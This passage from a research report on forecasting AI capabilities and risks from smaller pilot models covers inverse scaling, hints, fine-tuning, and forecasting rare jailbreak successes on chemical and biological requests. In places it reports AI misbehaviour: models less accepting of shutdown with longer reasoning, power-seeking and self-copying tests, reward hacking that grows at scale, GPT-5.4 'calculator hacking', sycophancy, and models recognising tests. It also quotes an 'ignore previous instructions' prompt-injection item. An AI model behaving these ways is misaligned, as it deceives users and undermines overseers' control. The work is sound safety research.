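A hacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal a company's data, but fails on the last, has not stolen it. An all-or-nothing score may be misleading about how models learn, but it's a reasonable measure of whether this attack succeeds. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 60%. The company's defenders would face a sudden increase in danger even if the model improved smoothly at each step.

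The strict score can also understate the danger, because real attackers can retry a failed step or get help with it. Suppose the model with 80% success per step can notice its failures and retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success. It would then succeed on 96% of steps and complete the attack 66% of the time, instead of 11%, without further training. A human expert who did the steps the model finds hardest might have the same effect. Developers therefore have reason to measure both single steps and whole attacks.

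Measuring single steps would give a developer a curve to extend before any pilot model completes an attack. But small errors in the forecast for each step become large errors for the whole attack. If a developer predicts 95% success per step and could be wrong by four percentage points either way, the chance of completing a ten-step attack could be anywhere from 39% to 90%. Whether that range is narrow enough to act on depends on where the developer has set its capability threshold.

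A smooth measure also gives warning only if someone tracks it beforehand. Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth curves on tasks where other researchers had already reported jumps. To find such a curve for a cyberattack in advance, a developer would have to think of the attack, break it into steps and score its pilot models on each step. If the next model finds a different route into the network, a curve for the expected route may be of little use in predicting that attack.

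The results on loss thresholds and random seeds make the problem harder, because even the right measure may stay flat until the ability appears. A developer could train several copies of its pilot models, or use techniques designed to predict jumps, such as training a small model further on the task. Without such steps, pilot models that all score at chance are weak evidence that the full model will be safe.

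## Behaviours that reverse or follow no trend

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow and then recovers, or improves and then falls, so a forecast based on the pilot models gets the direction of change wrong. This can be worse than having no trend to extrapolate, as when every pilot model scores at chance, because a false trend can mislead the developer.

In inverse scaling, task performance gets worse as models grow. The curve is U-shaped if performance later recovers, and an inverted U if performance improves and then declines. Any curve that changes direction is nonmonotonic. In noisy scaling, scores tend to move one way but scatter too much for a good forecast. In trendless scaling, scores have no visible relation to model size. These invented scores illustrate the patterns for three pilot models, a larger model and the planned one.

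| Pattern | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 | Pilot 3 | Larger model | Planned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 30% | 45% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| Inverted U | 30% | 45% | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Inverse | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| U-shaped | 50% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| Noisy | 30% | 48% | 41% | 66% | 58% |
| Trendless | 41% | 39% | 42% | 40% | 41% |

A developer with results from only the three pilots couldn't tell steady improvement from an inverted U, or inverse scaling from a U, because the scores in each pair are identical up to that point.

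### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest held in 2022 to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each entry included at least 300 test questions, an explanation of why the task mattered, and a chart of the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. Marking right answers as wrong can also produce inverse scaling, so the organisers paid people to answer a sample of the questions. On every winning task, these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

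The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes, mainly because the entries lacked convincing evidence that the failures would matter in the real world. Since the entrants were looking for inverse scaling, the number of winners doesn't indicate how common it is. But on most of the winning tasks, larger models did worse in most of the model families, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one company's training data.

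McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes.

| Proposed cause | Example from a winning task | What larger models tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| The model imitates human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answer no |
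| An easier task resembles the real one | Choose what a beagle is not: a dog or a pigeon | Choose the dog |
| Correct worked examples share a misleading pattern | Judge whether a bet was wise, after ten examples in which every wise bet won | Judge the bet by its outcome |

In the beagle example, small models score close to chance. Larger models can handle the question format and classify a beagle as a dog, but they answer as if the "not" weren't there, so they score below chance.

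These causes are plausible interpretations of the curves, but the contest didn't test them separately. The example about John's pet is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer to every question in that set is "yes". A model that came to prefer "no" for this kind of question would drop from 100% to zero without getting worse at logic.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI chose one of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, to illustrate the limits of its own forecasts for GPT-4. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one of the worked examples, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. The expected value of the bet, its average result over many plays, is

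0.91 × (−$900) + 0.09 × $5 = −$819 + $0.45 ≈ −$819

This is a terrible bet whether Michael wins or loses. He plays and loses $900, and the example's answer, that he made the wrong decision, is correct. In all ten worked examples, people lose the bad bets and win the good ones.

The model then gets a question that breaks this pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, so the expected value is about −$47, but he plays and wins $5. The right answer is still that he shouldn't have played. However, the worked examples fit equally well with judging a bet by its expected value or by whether the player won. A model that has picked up the second, simpler rule will answer that David chose well.

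Small models scored about 50%, as if guessing. Scores began to fall below that at around 10^22 training operations, as models became good enough to follow the wrong rule consistently. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. OpenAI then found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, and McKenzie and colleagues give its accuracy as 100%. A forecast that extended the trend from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

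Some of GPT-4's improvement may come from changes other than scale. McKenzie and colleagues weren't sure whether it belonged in the same series as its predecessors, or whether the version OpenAI tested had been trained with reinforcement learning. The improvement would have surprised a safety planner whatever its cause, because the forecast has to cover the model the developer builds.

### Trends that turn around

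In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google had already reported similar reversals. They ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As scale increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four.

Their suggested explanation is that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the real task. In a simple hypothetical case, a model answering two-option questions does the real task with probability t, does the distractor with probability d, and otherwise guesses. Its expected score is t + 0.5 × (1 − t − d).

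| Model | Does the real task (t) | Falls for the distractor (d) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 5% | 92.5% |

As models get larger, the score falls and then recovers, but the ability to do the real task rises throughout. Someone who saw only the scores of the small and medium models would conclude that the ability was disappearing.

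Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. They also had only four sizes of PaLM, so each apparent recovery rests on very few models. McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks. GPT-4 didn't recover on every task either, and its accuracy on the task about completing famous quotes was below that of every GPT-3 model.

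The prompt also affected the trend. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, performance on the four tasks where it still fell with model size became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance on four tasks improved steadily with size. A falling curve can therefore be partly due to poor elicitation, which a developer could check by trying several kinds of prompt on its pilot models.

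Performance on some tasks improves with scale and then gets worse. In a task called Prompt Injection, the model must capitalise sentences without obeying instructions in them. One sentence is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and list the seven dwarves. Models improved up to about 10^21 training operations, as they learned to copy the pattern. Beyond that, every model family got worse because the models began to follow the planted command. A developer whose pilot models all used less compute than this would have forecast that further scaling would make models harder to hijack. The organisers scored this task by loss, so part of the decline may only reflect growing confidence in wrong answers. But hidden commands are a real security problem for a model that reads untrusted documents, and McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to keep growing unless developers trained models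 to separate instructions from other text.

Trends can also reverse more than once. At 15 points during training, McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on copying sentences without correcting the errors. The largest model's score fell, recovered, and fell again near the end of the run.

### How common irregular trends are

Lourie and colleagues took an earlier study's results on 46 tests, which included several widely used benchmarks and had not been selected for inverse scaling. They checked whether scores improved along a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tests (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, alternately rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden jump.

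Seemingly minor choices could change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when they measured loss on web text, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons, so only the text used to measure loss could have reversed the result.

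Ten tasks appeared in two separate studies, and three of them followed different trends in each. The trend for Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one study but was smooth in the other, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed trendless in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The scoring rule can also change the trend. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models did better at forecasting events under the Brier score, but the same forecasts did worse under a rule that grades a whole range of predicted outcomes.

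The 39% figure describes one set of models and tests under current practice, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques might raise it. For now, a developer needs evidence that a particular task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

### What an average hides

Irregular trends on single tasks don't rule out good forecasts of general ability. Hu and colleagues point out that average performance over many tasks can still follow a smooth curve. Suppose a developer's forecasts for 100 tasks are each off by about 15 percentage points, and the errors are independent. The errors mostly cancel, so the forecast of the average is off by only about 1.5 points (15 divided by the square root of 100). Such a forecast helps a company judge whether its next model will be better overall.

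An average across tasks is little help in forecasting one dangerous capability, because the forecast for that task is still wrong by 15 points. The average could also hide a much larger error on that task, just as average loss can hide a large improvement on rare text about software exploits.

Average scores can hide cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models that process images as well as text, from four families, on eight benchmarks. The largest model in each family usually had the best or nearly the best overall score. But when pairs of models were compared on individual categories of question, the smaller model did better in 375 cases, about 3.6% of the comparisons. On 71 questions about basic economics, for instance, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 beat the 27-billion-parameter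 version by 39 percentage points.

Many of the smaller reversals could be due to chance. Only about a third of the 375 cases pass a conventional significance test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Models in the same family may also differ in their training data. The largest gaps are harder to dismiss. In 87% of the affected categories, scores fluctuated as model size increased instead of falling steadily.

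More flexible forecasting methods may handle some irregular curves. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict scores on 66 individual tasks, and its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. However, the network needs the model's scores from the first 20% of its training run, so this method can't provide a warning before the run begins. Its forecast for a single task could also be far off despite the low average error.

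### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This uses test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering. More reasoning usually improves performance, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which it makes performance worse.

In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant probabilities or code, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer about these details. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, which mattered most, and more to sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples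 of real students and their grades largely fixed this.

The researchers either asked for more or less reasoning, or took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On the fruit question, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model fell from 70% to 30% between the shortest and longest of the ranked answers, but there was no such drop when the model was asked to reason for longer. Long reasoning in the ranked answers may be a result of confusion rather than its cause, so the tests that set the length are better evidence about what extra reasoning does.

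Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning but in only 47% with the most reasoning. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and R1's barely changed. Most of the other safety questions produced flat or noisy results. Models' answers to a questionnaire may also not match what they would do if someone tried to turn them off.

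Longer reasoning did little harm to performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks or standard arithmetic tests. A developer therefore can't assume that performance which falls with model size will also fall with reasoning length, or the reverse. People can change the reasoning length after training, so a forecast for one length may not describe the model they use.

### Harmful tendencies that grow

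A larger model may be more capable and also more likely to do something harmful. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested whether agents that use websites on a person's behalf fall for dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. As the Qwen2.5-VL models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the share of tasks they completed rose from 11.7% to 38.6%, but the dark patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this could reflect competence, since an agent that gets lost on a website may never reach the manipulative button, but the user is still worse off if the agent finds the button and presses it.

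Other tendencies seem to improve with size. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that larger open models tended to be less deceptive. However, size accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores, and new versions within a family were sometimes more deceptive and sometimes less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed earlier work and found that the direction of the trend depends on the risk. Several studies found that larger models were more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Another found that, among Llama 3 models trained with a lie detector, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest to 14% in the largest.

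Canale also considers how much safety training a model needs to bring a given risk below a fixed target. If this amount is the sum of several power laws, he proves, measurements on small models underestimate how quickly it will grow. An invented example is

B = N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5

where N is the size of the model and B is the amount of safety training. At N = 1, the second term is only 1% of the first. A developer who fitted a single power law to models of size 1 and 10 would get an exponent of about 0.54 and forecast that a model of size 10,000 needs about 140 units. It would actually need 10,100, because the second term takes over. His measurements on Qwen2.5 models hint at something similar. The training needed to correct risky answers about their own dispositions grew roughly as the square root of size overall, but faster among the larger models. This is a small pilot by a single researcher,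 and he makes no claim that frontier models follow the same pattern.

The effect of a safety method can also reverse with scale. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied models with known bad behaviours, including reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Further training on the models' own outputs reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, the training didn't reduce reward hacking in any run and on average made it considerably worse, though it reduced emergent misalignment in all ten runs. Ten runs per behaviour is a small sample, but a developer who had tested the method only on smaller models could have used it to prevent reward hacking in a larger model and increased it instead.

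An ability score that falls and then recovers would mislead a developer differently from a harmful tendency that grows. Suppose the pilot models complete a hacking exercise 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, as in the U-shaped example. The developer might conclude that the planned model will be too weak to need stronger safeguards, and then find that it succeeds 95% of the time. Because a score can fall without the underlying ability falling, the developer could retest the pilot models with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and further training on the exercise before relying on the decline.

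If a harmful tendency grows, a developer's plan could fail even if every forecast of ability is correct. For example, a developer might correctly predict how well its next agent will use websites, and restrict access so that criminals can't misuse it, but not expect the agent to be easier to manipulate when it acts for ordinary users. To foresee this, the developer would have to measure the tendency separately in its pilot models, and again after post-training, since a method that made the pilots safer may have the opposite effect on the full model.

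## Methods for forecasting what smaller models do not yet show

When a developer's pilot models all fail a task, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Researchers have tried workarounds such as predicting scores from loss or making the task easier until small models can partly do it, but they have tested these only on ordinary benchmarks, mainly mathematics problems and exams. Other methods estimate how often a finished model will do something that testers may never have seen it do. Some of these have been tested on cases closer to real dangers, including requests for help making chemical and biological substances.

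### Predicting performance from loss

Meta's forecast for Llama 3 used a common two-step method: it predicted a loss from compute, then converted that loss into a score. The conversion works only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, earlier work found that this holds even when models differ in size, training settings, architecture or vocabulary, as long as the pretraining data are the same.

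A forecast from smaller models may not hold if the developer changes the training data, as developers often do. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares two series of models trained on the same sources of web text, code and mathematics, but in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. A developer who adds more code to the next model's training data may therefore need new pilot runs with that mixture.

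Hu and colleagues measured how much error comes from converting a model's loss into a score. They used each model's true loss as the input to the usual S-shaped curves, so any error had to come from the conversion. The error was about four times as large for models with different training data and architectures as for new copies of familiar models.

Ge and colleagues tried to improve the conversion from loss to benchmark scores by giving some tokens more weight than others when averaging the loss. They learned the weights from about 550 benchmark questions and the scores of more than 50 open models, then used smaller models to predict the scores of larger ones. The mean squared error was around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about three percentage points. Weighting could help forecast dangerous capabilities by giving rare but relevant text more influence on the average. But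 the weights are learned by comparing models with different scores, so the method can't learn them from a task on which every existing model scores zero.

Forecast accuracy also depends on how much less compute the pilots use than the planned model. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on the Pythia models using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They fitted a curve much like OpenAI's law for pass rates, with an added floor, and held out the results of the models trained with the most compute. Forecasts from compute became reliable only when the largest pilot had at least about 1/100 of the target model's compute. Even then, −log(pass rate) was off by about 10%, or about four percentage points for a true pass rate of 37%.

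Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability a model gives to a correct written solution. The fitted curve was much more stable and barely changed even when they used only models with 1/100,000 of the target's compute. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer would still need to predict that probability for the planned model.

*Small-Scale Experiments* says that after six years, scaling laws have "yet to fully deliver" on the promise of experiments that need little compute. It attributes much of the problem to poor tuning of small models. The researchers fitted curves to results from models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then tested the curves' predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see one,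 but it forecast poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so a thorough search is practical. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that even with good tuning, small errors in the loss forecast grow as it extrapolates further. A forecast of a dangerous capability would add the error from converting loss into a score.

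### Fine-tuning the pilot models

Another approach is to fine-tune smaller models on the task itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this makes a jump in performance appear in less capable models. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of task data and fitted a curve to show how the point at which the jump occurs shifts with the amount of data. They then used the curve to predict whether larger models would do better than chance when given a few examples in the prompt.

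Suppose scores on a task jump at 1% of the planned compute after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 3% after 1,000, and at 9% after 100. If the pattern continues, the jump will come at about 27% with ten examples, which is few enough to fit in a prompt. The developer would then expect the planned model to have the ability, even if every pilot model scores at chance without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU, a common-sense test and a grammar test, on which large open models had already shown jumps. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. The step from Meta's largest Llama 2 model to its largest Llama 3 model was much larger, at about 50 times as much compute. To forecast the result of a step that size with this method, a developer would have to train a model with about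 a quarter of the planned compute.

For a dangerous capability, the developer would also need examples of the dangerous task, which may be scarce or hazardous to produce. But fine-tuning would be useful even without the forecast, because if a pilot model can carry out an attack after a little extra training, someone who steals the model could train it the same way.

### Giving hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made problems easier by showing models part of the answer. They either gave a model the beginning of a worked solution or hid some of the words throughout it. They reworded the solutions so that they didn't state the final answer. More of the solution means a higher hint level, H, and the original test has H = 0.

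Scores rose smoothly with both the hint level and compute. The researchers therefore fitted a single S-shaped curve to both, with a floor for models that score close to zero. In a simplified form, it is

score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of training compute (to base 10) and the β's are fitted constants. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. To forecast the larger model's ordinary score, the researchers entered its compute and set H to zero.

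An invented example has β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −1, with C = 0 for the planned run.

| Compute, as a share of the planned run | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 62% |
| 1/100 | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 1 (forecast) | 27% | – | – |

Without hints, both pilots appear to fail, and a developer could easily mistake the gap between 0.4% and 2% for noise. When the pilots are given half the solution, the gap between 8% and 27% is easy to measure and indicates how much ten times more compute helps. Comparing the hinted scores within a row indicates how much the hints help. The developer can then subtract the effect of the hints and add the effect of the extra compute, which gives a forecast of 27% for the full model.

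The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Without hints, their GSM8K scores stayed near zero until about 10^22 operations. Partial solutions helped the weakest models only a little, so van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger hint. They gave the full solution to another model, which influenced each token the Delphi model wrote. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the 10^23 model's score of 25.9% to within three percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low.

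Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The tests included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by three points.

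The most promising result among these methods is a thousandfold extrapolation from models that scored near zero, but it depended on careful pilot runs. With one training run at each compute budget, instead of several at most of them, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The main comparisons also left out families in which even the largest model scored zero on the original test. Those cases matter to a safety team, which needs to know how often the method predicts an ability that never appears.

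Hints require a correct solution, and the strongest kind also requires a second model that can make good use of it. For a hacking exercise, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it, so someone would first have to carry out the attack. They haven't tried this on safety tests, but it could save money by requiring fewer attempts. On their mathematics test, one hinted attempt per problem ranked weak models about as well as five ordinary attempts, and they estimate that a single attempt at a cyber exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000.

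### What post-training could add

Forecasts based on pretraining can miss later improvements from post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how good a model could become after post-training, given its pretraining compute. They collected results from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at any given level of compute.

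At 10^24 operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. The curve is closer to what a safety planner needs than an average score, because a determined user may find a much better form of post-training than most people use. Ordinary pretrained models scored far below the curve on mathematics and instruction-following, but were already close to it on a test that depends more on knowledge.

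Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the following three months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the curve kept rising as post-training improved, so a curve fitted to earlier models soon became too low. A developer relying on the earlier curve could therefore underestimate what people will get out of a model a few months after its release.

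The two-point figure measures how far the curve missed its intended share, not the error in the predicted score. It is less impressive than it sounds, because a flat line that ignored compute missed by an average of 3.6 points across all the benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues made these checks only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so their results suggest that the relationship can last for a few months, but not that it would hold for a model much larger than any in the data.

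### Behaviours too rare for an ordinary test

Once a developer has a trained model, it can test the model directly, but a small test may miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every million queries. In 100 million queries, the developer should expect about 100 cases. If testers try 10,000 similar queries, their chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

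Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models handle billions a day. If a behaviour appears about once in a million queries, 99 out of 100 tests of 10,000 queries each would miss it. Testers would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The average rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. An average of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful reply, or that one query in a million produces it every time. In the second case, anyone who finds such a query can use it repeatedly.

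### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour, even if none did during testing. They then use the ten riskiest queries to forecast the highest chance in a larger set. To do this, they convert each query's chance, p, into the score −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.

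Suppose testers have 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line through these two points gives a forecast for rarer, riskier queries.

| Number of queries | Chance of success for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
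| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the testers had taken only one reply to each query, they would almost certainly have seen nothing. But according to the forecast, an attacker with a million queries could expect to find one that works about once in every 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a model generate 100,000 queries, then used up to 1,000 of them to forecast how likely the worst of as many as 90,000 others was to produce a harmful answer. In most tests, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would give one particular harmful answer. This calculation doesn't require the model to write the answer, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words.

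The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, the share rose to 86%. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. A safety team would usually prefer a forecast that is too high rather than too low, but frequent false alarms could lead developers to ignore the forecasts.

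In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues took at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword associated with each substance. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit the keyword more than half the time.

They also forecast whether different instructions from a developer could lead a model to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used multiple-choice questions, which are an imperfect guide to real behaviour. Where none of the test instructions had made the harmful answer more likely than not, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

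These experiments are closer to dangerous capabilities than the benchmark forecasts, but they mainly measure whether a model's refusals hold. A reply can contain the right keyword without giving usable instructions, and a model can't provide dangerous information it doesn't have. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to millions or billions, but haven't checked this. They also assume that later queries will resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when it fails.

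### Many attempts at each task

An attacker can also try the same query repeatedly. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over a set of tasks.

An average success rate isn't enough to predict pass@k. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, it will almost certainly solve nearly all of them given 1,000 attempts at each. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, extra attempts won't help.

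Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate how success rates vary across tasks by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They also give the model more attempts at the hardest tasks, since it soon solves the easy ones. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per task, they predicted success over as many as 1,000 attempts and compared the forecasts with 10,000 real attempts at each task. Their method did at least as well as earlier ones in every setting they tested.

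This method too has been tested on attempts to get past a model's safeguards, using AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. But it has trouble with tasks the model has never solved. When k, the number of attempts, is large, the forecast depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates close to zero, where testers have the least evidence. The method also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attackers who adapt their prompts and models that learn from feedback, either of which could make later attempts more successful.

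### Replaying conversations before release

To forecast behaviour in ordinary use, OpenAI has a new model answer messages from past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. If a behaviour's real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

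The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, a form of cheating in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives OpenAI's forecast as 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate as 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why the simulated rate was too low, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. The rate was still too low, so most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the service, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it believes was the main difference.

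The simulation also had trouble beating the simple forecast that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. It did better on 11 of 20 behaviours, but not on average by the measure OpenAI had chosen in advance. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better on 8. Such behaviours matter most for safety, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones will change that much.

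OpenAI registered its forecasts, but they used a method that it had updated after GPT-5.4's release. The result is good evidence about the method, but OpenAI could not have used these exact forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

Real conversations have an advantage because models rarely mistake them for tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, which would make the forecast too low. Researchers outside the company can use public conversations instead, although the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when OpenAI tried this.

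OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, and the one-in-a-million behaviour would be well below that limit. The study also covered only tendencies, not dangerous capabilities.

### What a developer needs before it can forecast

The methods differ in how early a developer can use them and in what it must already have.

| Method | What the developer needs | When it can help |
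|---|---|---|
| Loss converted into scores | Similar models that already succeed at the task | Before training |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the task and fairly large pilot models | Before the full run |
| Hints | Correct solutions | Before training |
| Post-training curves | Scores from many models with similar compute | Before training |
| Worst-query forecasts | The trained model and representative queries | Before release |
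| Forecasts over many attempts | The trained model and some successful attempts | Before release |
| Simulated conversations | The trained model and recent conversations | Before release |

For all of these forecasts, developers must first name what they want to forecast. To use hints, for instance, a developer must have thought of an attack and know how to carry it out. OpenAI's simulation can partly avoid this, because an automated search of the replies can look for new kinds of misconduct. OpenAI found that such a search would have discovered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. But the search only works on replies from a finished model, and OpenAI would still have had to name the behaviour before forecasting its rate.

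A developer could apply the methods for rare behaviour to its pilot models, but would then have to predict how the results change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues did something close to this on GSM8K when they forecast a larger model's success over as many as 10,000 attempts. For that many attempts, the pilots had to be even closer to the target in compute, with at least about 1/30 as much. None of these studies included a similar forecast for a dangerous task.

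Without a forecast, a developer learns about rare dangerous behaviour only after paying for the training run. It can still delay the release or add safeguards, but it already has a model that someone could steal or that its own staff could misuse.

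## Whether training loss can stand in for dangerous capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the company's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in pretraining, which shows up as lower loss. He therefore proposes that developers watch loss instead of forecasting each dangerous ability. They could agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

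### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. The higher the probability a model gives to the actual next token, the fewer bits it takes to store that token, so better prediction means better compression. In his account, later steps such as prompting and reinforcement learning mostly bring out abilities that pretraining already created.

OpenAI has long tracked its models' loss on held-out data. The essay charts this loss for models since GPT-3.5, measured on what Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of company code. Pachocki gives the figures as log-perplexity. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is, they correspond to these probabilities.

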